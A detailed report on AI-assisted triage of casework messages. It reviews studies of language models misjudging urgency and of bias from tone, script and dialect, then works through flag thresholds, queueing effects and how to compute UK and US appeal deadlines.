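Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact rates are dated. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tests somewhat newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. With so few questions, their ranking could be partly due to chance.

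Newer versions of a model don't always judge urgency better. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions in four model families. Gemini Pro's overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points from version 2.5 to 3.1, but it went from missing no emergencies to missing one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught two emergencies that Sonnet 4 had missed, but its overall accuracy was 5.4 percentage points lower. An office should repeat its own tests when its supplier changes the model its software uses, even if the new model is better at nearly everything else.

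### Tone, typos and greetings

Average results can hide that a model handles some people's writing worse than others'. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT researchers, tested this by changing how patients' messages were written while trying to keep the medical content the same. The researchers added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, anxious hedging or "colourful" emotional language, among other changes. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all of which are now old.

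On average, changing a message flipped the advice on whether to manage the problem at home about 7 percentage points more often than rerunning the original message did. Models also wrongly told people to stay at home more often when the message was changed, by about 4 points on average and 6 for colourful language. Typos had a smaller effect, of just under 2 points. Women were more likely than men to receive wrong advice not to see a clinician.

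The group's follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared models with practising doctors. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors on the original messages (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell 10 points when the messages were rewritten to be more emotional. Rewriting can accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers separately analysed the cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same. In those cases, the doctors' accuracy barely changed, while GPT-4o's fell 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell 13.

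The two studies disagree about the direction of the error. In the 2025 study, the models recommended less care for the altered messages, while in the 2026 study they more often recommended care that people didn't need. Different models and reference answers could explain the disagreement. Either way, two claimants with the same problem could get different places in the queue because one writes in a panic. A single correction, such as moving every emotional message up a level, wouldn't fix this.

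Human staff have the same problem. *How patients write portal messages* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports an analysis of 3.6 million messages that patients at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, sent to their clinicians between 2021 and 2023. A nurse or medical assistant usually read each message first and decided whether to pass it on. Clinicians replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. They replied to 49.7% of threads of at least 200 words and 21.0% of messages of 25 words or fewer.

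Black patients were 3.7 percentage points less likely than White patients to get a reply from the clinician they had written to. Writing style accounted for 48% of that gap, and the topic of the message for under 6%. Style also accounted for 60.5% of the gap between patients with only a high-school education and graduates. The researchers couldn't show that style caused these differences, and a reply from a patient's own doctor isn't a measure of urgency. In Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds*, lead author Mitchell Tang plausibly suggests that style may influence how staff perceive messages because they have to judge them quickly.

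Message C, from the woman who has left an abusive partner, is 18 words long and has no greeting. A model trained on which messages staff passed on in the past could learn to rank messages like hers low. DWP's journal tool learned in a similar way, from its specialists' past flags.

Tang and his colleagues suggest that AI could summarise a message's clinical content and filter out its style. That might help someone who writes bluntly or at great length, but it would be dangerous for Message A. A filter could easily discard the only sign of danger, "It won't be anyone's problem for much longer", as a grumble. An office could instead score both the original and a plain version, and use the more urgent score. This would produce more false alarms, but a brusque tone would do less to lower a message's priority.

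Only some personal details should affect urgency. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one personal detail at a time, such as a need for an interpreter, homelessness or worries about safety at home, to children's emergency cases. They told ten open models to ignore these details. Qwen2.5-7B still changed its rating 16% of the time, though training on triage cases cut this to about 5%. Bigger models and medical models weren't consistently less affected.

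Some of those changes are justified. The Emergency Severity Index treats domestic violence as a high-risk situation, and homelessness may be the main reason someone writes to a housing office. An office has to decide which facts should affect urgency before it can call a change in the rating bias. For example, having nowhere to sleep tonight should make a request more urgent, but needing an interpreter shouldn't make it less urgent.

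### Other languages and dialects

Many people write Hindi, Punjabi or Nepali in Latin letters, as in the "Bachcha move nahi kar raha" that TRACE had to interpret. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, tested models on 3,153 real messages about pregnancy and newborn babies. About four in five of the Hindi messages were romanised, meaning in Latin letters. The models could answer "emergency", "non-emergency" or "insufficient information". These are averages for the best four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3:

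| How the models rated true emergencies | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |

Recall is poor for both groups and hardly differs between them. Which group's emergencies are missed more often depends on how the office handles messages labelled "insufficient information". If staff read those messages promptly, they would see about 85% of the romanised emergencies and 79% of those in native script. They would also have more to read, because the models gave that label to 25% of romanised non-emergencies, about twice the share for native script. If the messages are left unread, romanised emergencies are slightly more likely to be missed. The models also disagreed with one another more often on romanised messages, which can be a warning sign.

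Converting romanised messages first recovered most of the loss. When GPT-4o put them back into native script, its score on a combined measure of recall and precision rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above the 78.5 it scored on messages originally written in native script. Translating them into English helped a little less.

Even a fluent translation can change how urgent a message sounds. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) used 100 crisis scenarios translated into 29 languages. People rated a scenario's urgency consistently across languages, but models' ratings varied widely. In one example, Llama 3.2 rated the same scenario anywhere from "not urgent" to "critical". Llama 3.2 is a small model that officially supports only eight languages, so a leading model would probably do better.

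The translation systems tested were more reliable when translating into English than out of it. They struggled with Tigrinya and Dari, which many asylum seekers from Eritrea and Afghanistan speak. An immigration office would therefore take a bigger risk by machine-translating its replies than the messages it receives. It should keep each incoming message next to its translation so that an interpreter can check doubtful phrases.

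Dialect is harder to check because the words look familiar. In African American English, "he be waiting outside my job" means he waits there regularly. If a summary changed this to "he is waiting outside my job", a caseworker would read about a single event and miss a pattern of stalking. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is about this kind of correction. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) links bias to asking a model to compare texts, which is one way to rank a queue, so scoring each message separately may be safer. There is little evidence on how dialect affects urgency ratings, and the effects may well differ for British regional dialects.

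### Relatives, and people who play things down

A confused or psychotic person is unlikely to tell a benefit office about their condition, so the warning may come from a daughter or a neighbour. For this reason, about a quarter of the messages in the 15-chatbot study came from someone else, but its headline results combine them with messages from the people themselves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer a small clue that it matters who tells the story. A doctor checked their 60 rewritten cases and rejected eight for altering the content or urgency, including one that had moved the story into a relative's voice.

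When a relative writes about someone's case, staff may need that person's permission before they discuss it, and a system could file the message under "no consent on record" and do nothing more with it. The office doesn't need permission to read a warning, so the model should judge the message's urgency before anyone checks for consent.

People also understate their problems. In the ChatGPT Health study, playing down the symptoms shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *chatgpt under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. If 10% of patients would otherwise have got the less urgent advice, that odds ratio would raise the share to about 57%. The study found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care.

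Models differ a lot in how well they judge urgency. In the Macquarie team's first experiment, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 versions of the two symptom-only cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 16 of the 32, and tended not to when the message played down the symptoms. Message B includes a request not to treat it as urgent, and an office should test its model with sentences like that.

A message from someone hiding abuse may contain no sign of it. None of these studies measures how often a model detects abuse that the sender conceals or only hints at, and such a test would be difficult to build. Researchers usually label a message from what it contains or what staff knew, so they would label a message as safe if the woman who sent it had never told anyone about the abuse. A model that flagged abuse on weaker evidence would also produce false accusations, so using safe contact methods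 for everyone remains the better protection.

### Benefit, housing and immigration messages

Very little testing has been published outside medicine. DWP has published recall and precision for its journal tool, which isn't a language model, but not for its paper-post scanner, which uses a small, old language model. There seems to be no published test of how well current models judge the urgency of housing or immigration messages.

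Some of the medical findings probably carry over to other casework. A model whose advice changes with a patient's tone is unlikely to be more consistent about rent arrears, and a missing category will cause problems in any queue. But an office can't use the medical error rates to estimate how many evictions a model would miss. The 5.5%, for example, comes from psychiatric emergencies described in full, in several hundred words. Legal urgency also depends on rules that the message may not mention. A doctor can recognise an asthma attack from the symptoms, but nobody can tell from the wording of Message B whether the sender has two days left to appeal or twenty.

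## Setting the threshold and ordering the queue

Whichever model an office uses, it still has to choose a threshold, the probability of urgency at which staff see a flag. It also has to choose the order in which staff read the messages, because moving one forward makes others wait. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an urgent message than to flag a routine one.

### The cost of a miss

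Let p be the probability that a message is urgent, C_false the cost of flagging a routine message, and C_miss the cost of leaving an urgent one unflagged. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version and points out that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money.

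Suppose an office decides that missing one urgent message is as bad as raising 49 needless flags. The threshold for flagging is then 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. If a model estimates a 5% chance that Message A's last line is about suicide, flagging it has an expected loss of 0.95 needless flags, and ignoring it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 49, or 2.45. The office should flag it, even though the sender is probably just moving out. For a message at 1%, the expected losses would be 0.99 and 0.49, so the office should leave it unflagged.

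The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse a miss is taken to be than a false alarm. A threshold of 20%, like the one in the invented journal example, implies that a miss is only four times as bad. Standard classifiers in effect use 50%, which makes the two mistakes equally bad. DWP doesn't publish its threshold, but its precision is 15.3%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, those of the flagged messages average 15.3%, and the threshold must be lower than that because all of them are above it. DWP would then be treating a miss as at least five and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and possibly far worse.

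Missing one message can do more harm than missing another. Elkan gives the example of card fraud, where a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of the payment, so it should be more suspicious of large ones. Similarly, an office might accept 499 needless flags to find one suicidal message, which gives a threshold of 0.2%, and keep the 2% threshold for other problems.

All this assumes that a message scored at 2% has a 2% chance of being urgent. An office can't rely on a chatbot's own confidence, since the ratings in the psychiatric test were almost always "high". The scores may still put messages in roughly the right order, in which case Elkan advises finding the cutoff by experiment. The office would sort past messages by score, have experienced staff label them, and look for the score at which about one message in 50 is urgent.

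The scores are also wrong when the base rate in live messages differs from the rate in the training data. Suppose 1% of the training messages were urgent, but only 0.2% of live messages are. By Elkan's correction, a live message that the model scores at 5% has only about a 1% chance of being urgent, so an office with a 2% threshold would flag it by mistake.

### Who should set the costs

False alarms take up the office's time, while missing an urgent message harms the sender. Staff see false alarms every day and may never hear about a miss, so an office that adjusts its threshold whenever staff complain will probably keep raising it. DWP's monitoring could also raise the threshold. DWP tracks the journal tool's accuracy and precision, and can retrain the model if either becomes unacceptable. But accuracy is nearly useless for judging how well the tool finds such rare messages, and precision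 usually improves as the threshold rises, even though more urgent messages go unflagged.

Whoever has to answer for missed cases, such as the MP or the official responsible for safeguarding, should therefore decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. A supplier or a data scientist can calculate the threshold from that decision but has no particular authority to make it. Caseworkers, advisers and people who have been through a crisis can help if the office asks them something concrete, such as how many routine messages they would open today to stop one like Message A waiting until Thursday. Some will answer that no number is too high, which would set the threshold at zero and flag every message, leaving staff with the queue they started with.

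The office should also publish the ratio it chose. This would show the public how much weight the office gives to a missed person without revealing which words trigger a flag.

### A month of journal messages

DWP's figures allow a rough estimate of how many flags and misses a large office has to deal with. About 1% of the messages in the training data were urgent (53,635 of about 5.41 million). If the same share of the 2 million monthly journal messages were urgent, there would be about 19,800 a month. With 79.7% recall, the tool would catch about 15,800 of them and miss about 4,000. With 15.3% precision, it would flag about 103,000 messages in total, and about 87,500 of those would be false alarms.

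This is only an illustration, because DWP doesn't publish the live share. The non-urgent training messages were a random sample, so urgent messages may well be rarer in the live queue than in the training data. If the live share were 0.2% and the published recall and precision still held, the tool would flag about 21,000 messages a month and miss about 800. Recall is probably lower than DWP's figure, though, so the tool would probably miss more in either case.

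The main harm from 87,500 false alarms is the delay to everybody else, which depends on how busy the staff are. False alarms don't add to the number of messages case managers have to read, since they are supposed to read every message anyway.

### What flags do to waiting times

Queueing theory has a standard model for this. One caseworker handles one message at a time, and messages arrive at random. The caseworker always takes flagged messages first, oldest first, but finishes the message in hand before starting another. The average waits are then:

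W1 = R / (1 − r1)

W2 = R / ((1 − r1)(1 − r1 − r2))

- W1 is the average time before the caseworker opens a flagged message, and W2 is the same for an unflagged one.
- r1 is the share of the caseworker's time that flagged messages take up, and r2 is the share that unflagged ones take up. Together they are the load, which must be below 100%.
- R is the average time left on the message in hand when a new one arrives, counting zero if the caseworker is free.

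Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*, derive both formulas by adding up what a new message waits for. A flagged message waits for the one in hand (R) and the flagged ones ahead of it (r1 × W1). An unflagged message waits for the one in hand, everything ahead of it, and any flagged messages that arrive while it is waiting and go ahead of it (r1 × W2).

Suppose the load is 95% and handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most messages are quick and a few take a very long time. R is then 0.95 of an average handling time. In the table below, the 5.2% row uses DWP's recall and the share of messages flagged in the journal illustration. The recall figures for 10%, 30% and 50% are invented. All waits are in average handling times.

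| Share flagged | Recall | Flagged messages wait | Unflagged messages wait | Average urgent message waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 5.2% | 79.7% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 4.9 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.0 | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 95% | 1.3 | 26.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 97% | 1.8 | 36.2 | 2.8 |
| All | 100% | 19.0 | – | 19.0 |

If a message takes 15 minutes to handle on average, the wait without flags is nearly five working hours. Flagging 5.2% of messages cuts the wait to 15 minutes for those messages and adds 15 minutes for the rest.

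The last column uses a formula from *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a study by US Food and Drug Administration researchers of software that flags urgent scans for radiologists. The average urgent case waits recall × W1 + (1 − recall) × W2. With DWP's recall, that is 0.797 × 1.0 + 0.203 × 20.0, or about 4.9 handling times, and missed messages account for 84% of it. An urgent message that the tool misses waits 20 handling times, slightly longer than the 19 it would have waited with no tool.

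Flagging more messages helps at first because it catches more of the urgent ones and hardly slows the others. In the table, raising the share flagged from 5.2% to 10% cuts the average urgent wait from 4.9 to 3.0, while unflagged messages wait only 5% longer. Past a certain point, the flagged messages start to delay one another. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern, with the benefit rising and then falling back to zero once the software flags everything.

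Flags can't reduce the average wait across all messages if flagged and unflagged messages take equally long to handle. By a theorem of the computer scientist Leonard Kleinrock, that average is then the same whatever order the caseworker chooses. It is 19 in every row of the table.

The benefit also depends on how busy the office is. Thompson and colleagues modelled a clinic with one radiologist, who takes 10 minutes per scan, and software with 95% recall. When scans took up 30% of the radiologist's time, the software saved urgent patients about two minutes. At 80%, the saving was about an hour according to their text, but about 36 minutes according to their chart. The chart must be closer to the truth, since the average wait without the software would be only 40 minutes.

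With several caseworkers, everyone waits less, but unflagged messages still wait 20 times as long as flagged ones at 95% load, according to the formula in lecture notes from the Technion. At a load above 100%, flagged messages would still wait only about one handling time, but the backlog of unflagged ones would grow without limit, as Odoni (2006) explains in *Queueing Systems*. Urgent messages that the AI failed to flag may then never get an answer.

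### When some of the labels are wrong

The simplest ordering rule treats each label as correct. Odoni shows that if the harm from waiting rises steadily, an office should divide the harm from an hour's delay by the handling time and start with the case that has the highest result. When delay is equally harmful in two cases, the quicker one goes first, so a ten-minute appeal form shouldn't wait behind an hour-long housing case.

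However, harm often grows faster the longer people wait, and some labels are wrong. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) adjust the rule for both problems in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*. They calculate the harm of delaying each group from the messages it actually contains, including mislabelled ones, and from how long its oldest message has waited.

In the journal illustration, 15.3% of flagged messages and about 0.2% of unflagged ones are urgent. Suppose that delaying an urgent message does 100 times as much harm as delaying a routine one that has waited as long, and that every message takes equally long to handle. The average harm from delay is then 0.153 × 100 + 0.847 × 1, or about 16, for a flagged message and about 1.2 for an unflagged one. If this harm rises in proportion to the time waited, the oldest unflagged message should go first once it has waited about 13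 times as long as the oldest flagged one. An office that assumed every flagged message was urgent and every unflagged one routine would wait until the ratio reached 100.

Lee and colleagues prove that their rule is close to optimal for a single, very busy worker. They also tested it in a simulated queue of online comments awaiting moderation, where it clearly beat the best of 672 versions of a more complex system that learned how to order the queue by trial and error. They recommend choosing between classifiers by the delays each would cause, because a more accurate one doesn't necessarily shorten the waits that matter.

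One kind of mistake can also hurt the queue's performance more than the other. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information (2021)* proves that when a queue puts short jobs first, mistaking too many short jobs for long ones can make it perform about as badly as first come, first served, while mistaking long jobs for short ones does much less damage.

Staff can also limit the damage from false alarms. Cho, Henderson and Shmoys (2022), in *Scheduling with Predictions*, consider a radiologist who finds out partway through a case whether it is really urgent and can set it aside. They prove that, in a simplified version of the problem, the best policy is a threshold rule for when to set a case aside. A caseworker who sees within a minute that a flagged message is routine could likewise put it back and open the next flagged one. The table assumes that staff deal fully with every false alarm, so if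 they did this instead, the drawbacks of a low threshold would be smaller than the table indicates.

### Keeping unflagged messages from sinking

An office can protect the messages its AI misses in several ways, and each has a catch.

**Priority should rise with waiting time.** *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026) simulated an Indian outpatient department with 368 invented patients. Its system rescored everyone every five minutes and gave points for waiting, so that low-priority patients wouldn't wait forever. But the points seem too few to prevent that. As described, waiting could add at most 0.06 to a patient's score, while moving from "high" to "critical" urgency added 0.11. Low-urgency patients waited 142 minutes on average, compared with 86 under simple fixed rules. An office should check that a message that waits long enough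 reaches the top of the queue.

In the same simulation, ratings mostly went up. Rescoring patients and using their histories increased the number rated high-urgency from 36 to about 178. Their average wait was 52 minutes, compared with 1 minute for the high-urgency group under the fixed rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fixed rules left many of those patients in lower groups. Still, casework staff need to be able to lower a rating after reading a message, or the top group will fill up.

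Reserving some of the staff's time for less urgent cases can backfire. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities (2026)* models patients waiting for hospital beds who become more urgent after eight hours on average. Giving the urgent group less priority also lengthened the wait for a patient far back in the less urgent group, because that patient would probably become urgent before getting a bed. The same can happen with appeals, since a case that isn't urgent today may be urgent by the time someone reads it.

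**Every message should have a maximum wait.** This protects against a missed urgent message, whatever the cause, so the limit should be shorter than the shortest deadline a message might conceal. It works only if staff can keep up, because in an overloaded office most messages would reach the limit and the queue would go back to first come, first served.

**It is worth scanning the unflagged messages again.** In the journal illustration, about one unflagged message in 470 is urgent, so staff who read 1,000 at random would find about two. A second tool that works differently could do better. Suppose it caught half of the 4,000 urgent messages that the first tool missed and wrongly flagged 1% of the other unflagged messages. It would find about 2,000 more urgent messages and raise 19,000 false alarms, or roughly nine for each urgent one. That is well below the invented office's limit of 49,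 and the average urgent wait would fall from 4.9 handling times to 3.0. A second tool that tended to miss the same messages as the first would find far fewer.

People can also do a second scan. In its journal guidance, DWP requires staff to highlight any message that raises concerns about a claimant's wellbeing if the automatic flag hasn't appeared. But staff can do this only once they open the message, at the end of the long wait.

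**The queue should have several levels of urgency.** *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (1961), an early paper on misclassified customers, recommends a "mixed" middle group for people whom staff can't classify with certainty. Suppose an office at 95% load puts the most clearly urgent 2% of messages in the top group and a doubtful 10% in the middle. The top group would wait 1.0 handling times, the middle group 1.1 and the rest 21.4. Being unsure about a message therefore adds almost nothing to its sender's wait, as long as the middle group stays small.

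In *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, Argon and Ziya rank every customer by the probability that they belong in the high-priority group. This works better than sorting customers into any fixed number of groups when the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate. When the harm accelerates, ranking by probability alone performs poorly in their simulations, and sorting into two groups does well. In casework, someone can lose their home because of a few more days' wait, so a small number of groups with an allowance for waiting time is probably safer than a single ranking.

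### Ranking an inbox two messages at a time

Language models can also produce a full ranking without sorting messages into categories. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) present PMR-Bench, a test in which a model reads two patients' messages and decides which is more urgent. They chose comparisons partly because clinicians disagree about what counts as "urgent" and partly because categories leave many messages tied.

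To sort an inbox, the model compares every pair of messages twice, once in each order, because models can favour whichever message comes first. Each message scores points for the comparisons it wins, with more points for clearer wins, and the inbox is then sorted by score. Thirty messages make 435 pairs and so require 870 runs. The 2,000 emails that one MP's office can receive in a month would make about 2 million pairs, although the office could reuse old comparisons and run only the new ones when a message arrives.

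PMR-Bench has 1,569 messages, some from a Reddit forum, some written by medical experts and some from real patients at an American hospital. The best model overall was a version of Google's MedGemma with 27 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on the task. These are its results, where guessing would score 50%:

| Messages | Correct before extra training | Correct after | Very different urgency, after | Similar urgency, after |
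|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76% | 88% | 98% | 87% |
| Written by experts | 72% | 73% | 93% | 60% |
| Real patients | 68% | 77% | 92% | 72% |

The trained model was good at telling an emergency from a cold, but much less reliable when two messages were similarly urgent. People also had this difficulty to some extent, and two annotators agreed on 17 of 20 pairs. Real inboxes are probably harder, because the researchers kept only the pairs of Reddit and hospital messages in which the clinicians' replies made it clear who was more urgent. They didn't test the leading commercial models, which might do better.

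Gatto and colleagues also had the models sort three inboxes of about 30 messages. The score rises when urgent messages are near the top, falls when they are near the bottom, and averages zero for a random order. On the real messages, the best pairwise system scored 0.77 and the best system that assigned categories scored 0.66. The gap was similar for the other two inboxes. But each result comes from one small inbox, and five of the 31 real messages were emergencies, a far higher share than in a casework queue.

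The researchers warn that a low-urgency message could stay at the bottom of the queue as newer ones arrive above it. They suggest factoring in how long each message has waited, and mention health systems that require a reply within 72 hours. They assume that clinicians eventually deal with every message, but many casework offices can't promise that.

A ranking also doesn't set a threshold for acting, because the top message on a quiet day may be trivial, while the tenth on a bad day may be from someone with no food. Comparing messages side by side may worsen dialect bias too. An office that wants to try pairwise ranking could use it to order messages that are already flagged, where a mistake would delay a response by minutes.

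### Learning the words that trigger a flag

If flagged messages wait one handling time and the rest wait 20, people have a good reason to find out what triggers a flag. Claimants might learn to write "no food" or "can't go on" whatever their situation, advice websites might spread the phrases, and chatbots might add them without the sender knowing why.

There seems to be no published evidence on how often this happens in casework. The closest evidence comes from the English patients who changed their answers until their GP's online form accepted the request, although they were making urgent problems look routine.

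This puts people who don't learn the words most at risk. In the waiting table, when half the queue has a flag, the wait rises only from 1.0 to 1.8 for flagged messages but from 20 to 36 for unflagged ones. Those still writing plainly would tend to be people who have no adviser, speak little English, or, like the sender of Message B, don't want to make a fuss.

Retraining could make this worse. Suppose 100 messages contain "no food" and 60 of them are urgent. If 200 people with routine problems start using the phrase, the urgent share falls from 60% to 20%. A retrained model would give the phrase less weight and be less likely to flag someone who really has no food.

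Keeping the phrases secret offers some protection. But it also prevents outsiders from finding gaps in the list, and advisers will work out some of the phrases anyway. An office can protect the queue better by relying on facts that are harder to invent, such as a stopped payment in its own records or the date on a refusal letter. Stating a maximum wait and keeping to it would also help, because people have less reason to exaggerate if a plain message gets an answer in reasonable time.

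Staff shouldn't respond by distrusting flagged messages. The Home Office's distrust of detainees weakened the Rule 35 process, and a caseworker who assumes that "no food" is a trick will sooner or later ignore someone who is hungry. A flag moves a message up the queue but doesn't award any money, so an exaggerated message takes a few minutes of a caseworker's time and slightly delays others. Too many false flags can also lead staff to ignore flags, but that is a reason to improve the system or hire more staff, not to doubt the sender.

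## Reading and computing legal deadlines

An urgency score is a poor way to find a deadline like Message B's, because the covering note is calm and the date is in an attachment. With a deadline, unlike the risk in Message A, nobody has to estimate a probability. Once an office knows what the decision was and when the clock started, it can work out the last day exactly. It should do this for every message that attaches or mentions a decision, however low the message's urgency score. The work can be split up like this:

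1. A language model reads the message and its attachments, identifies the decision, and copies out the dates with the words around them.
2. A table that a person maintains supplies the time limit, the event that starts the clock and the rule on late applications.
3. Ordinary code counts the days, allowing for weekends and holidays.
4. A caseworker sees the answer with its working and checks it against the letter.

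If the date is missing or unreadable, or the table has no row for the decision, the message should count as urgent until someone has checked it.

### Identifying the decision

One letter can set two deadlines. When the US Social Security Administration decides that a person is no longer disabled, that person has 60 days to appeal. But they have only 10 days to ask in writing to keep their payments during the appeal, according to the Social Security Administration's *Disability Sample Guide Letters* (2026). Both periods start the day after the letter arrives, which the agency assumes is five days after the date printed on it. Its staff manual, in *Notification of a Title II Overpayment* (2026), gives the totals as 65 and 15 days from the date of the letter.

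A system that stored only the 60-day deadline could leave someone without an income for the whole appeal. The system should show both dates, but it shouldn't request the payments automatically, because a person who loses the appeal may have to pay them back.

The deadline can also depend on the reason for the decision. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US benefit for disabled or older people with little money. *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Appeals Process* (2025) explains that if the agency cuts someone's SSI for a non-medical reason, they can appeal after the 10 days but within the 60, and the agency will restore the old payment after a temporary drop. If the reason is medical, they have to ask to keep the old payment within the 10 days. The model therefore has to extract both the change in payment and the reason for it.

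### Finding the date that starts the clock

Official sources can disagree about when a time limit starts. *The Tribunal Procedure (First-tier Tribunal) (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) Rules 2014* govern appeals by people in the UK against immigration and asylum refusals, and require the tribunal to receive the appeal within 14 days after the Home Office sends the decision. The government's guidance for lawyers, *Immigration and asylum paper appeals for legal professionals*, also counts from the day of sending. But its guide for the public, *Appeal against a visa or immigration decision*, gives people 14 days from the date they received the letter.

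Suppose the Home Office posts a refusal on 1 December and it arrives on 4 December. Under the rules, the last day to appeal is 15 December, but someone following the public guide would think it was 18 December. An AI that looked up the time limit on the government's website could repeat the mistake and cite an official page for it. The refusal letter may not settle the matter either. *Immigration Tribunal Appeals*, a practical guide written by barristers, reports that refusals often refer to old rules based on when the letter counts as delivered.

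The date printed on a letter isn't always the date it was posted. The Children's Legal Centre tells young people that the postmark on the envelope usually shows when the Home Office sent a decision, and *Unsuccessful applications appeals and other challenges*, on the London government website, recommends keeping the envelope as evidence. Few people will think to photograph the envelope for their MP. Until the office has seen it, the software should count from the date on the letter, which will normally give the earlier deadline.

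Citizens Advice's *Challenging a benefit decision* warns that Universal Credit claimants might get a decision as a message in their online account instead of a letter. A claimant who writes to an adviser that "they've said no again" may therefore have no letter to attach, and the adviser has to ask when the message appeared.

A model can also pick the wrong date from a letter that includes the dates of the application, an interview and the last payment. It can misread a date such as 03/04/2026, which means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. Having the model copy out the words around the date helps a caseworker spot these errors. Code can reject a decision date that falls after the message arrived.

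None of the medical tests of urgency scored a model on finding a date in a refusal letter or working out a legal time limit, so they don't show how often models make such errors. An office should test this on its own past letters and count wrong dates separately from missing ones, because a message with a missing date goes to a person, while a wrong date can make an urgent message look as if it can wait. Even if a model made no errors on 200 letters, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

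### The limits in December 2026

The UK benefit row below concerns mandatory reconsideration, in which the department looks at its decision again. The government's *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)* sets the normal limit at one month.

| Decision | Time limit | Clock starts | If the person is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK benefit decision: mandatory reconsideration | One month | Date on the decision letter | They need a good reason, such as a hospital stay or a bereavement |
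| UK immigration or asylum refusal: appeal from inside the UK | 14 days | When the Home Office sends the decision | They must ask for more time and explain the delay, and the tribunal decides |
| US Social Security decision: appeal | 60 days | When the notice arrives, presumed to be five days after its date | They need a good reason |
| US Social Security finding that a disability has ended: keeping payments during the appeal | 10 days | As above | They need a good reason |
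| US immigration judge's decision: appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals | 30 days, but 10 days for most decisions from 17 December | The judge's decision | The Board will not extend the limit |

A table of deadlines needs many rows for eviction, because the time a tenant has to answer a landlord's court claim depends on the place and the type of claim. California extended it from five court days to ten at the start of 2025. An office should enter the rule for each court its constituents or clients deal with, and treat eviction papers from anywhere else as urgent.

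### Why a model shouldn't supply the limit from memory

The last row of the table gives the time limit for appealing against an American immigration judge's decision, which was 30 days at the start of 2026. In February the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, published an interim rule, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), that would have cut the limit to 10 days from 9 March. A federal court struck down that part on 8 March, so the limit stayed at 30 days. The court did so mainly because the government hadn't followed the required procedure for public comment, as Sury (2026) explains in *New BIA Procedural Rules*.

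The government then took comments and published a final rule on 17 November. According to *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* (Lerner, 2026), most people whose decisions come on or after 17 December will have 10 days to appeal. The deadline stays at 30 days for many asylum cases, but not if the judge refused asylum on certain grounds, such as applying more than a year after arrival without a valid exception.

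A model trained on text from before February would give the deadline as "30 days", which is right until 16 December and wrong for most decisions after that. A model trained on text that covered the interim rule but not the court case would have wrongly given "10 days" all spring and summer. Searching the web doesn't reliably fix this. Lerner points out that the government's online copy of the regulations already shows the 10-day limit, although it isn't yet in force.

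An automatic feed of new rules could fail too. NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an index entry for the final rule, bases the rule's status on its published effective date and notes that it doesn't record court rulings. A table updated automatically from such dates would have switched to 10 days on 9 March, one day after the court struck the change down.

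Officials and their software may have made the same mistake. In *Deadline for Appealing an Immigration Judge Decision* (2026), a memo from 13 March, the agency's director, Daren Margolin, responded to reports that some judges were telling people they had 10 days to appeal and that the courts' case-information website showed the same limit. The agency couldn't confirm the reports because nobody had supplied case numbers, and Margolin doesn't mention anyone who lost an appeal as a result. But someone who saw the 10-day limit on the twelfth day could have given up with 18 days left.

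The table therefore needs an owner who keeps up with changes in the law, and each row needs a source, the date it was last checked and the period when it applies. The code should choose a row by the date of the decision, not by today's date. Someone whose decision came on 8 December would have until 7 January to appeal, even though the 10-day rule takes effect between those dates. Lerner notes that the new rule doesn't expressly guarantee the full 30 days for a decision made on 16 December, so it is safer for an office to use the shorter limit near the changeover.

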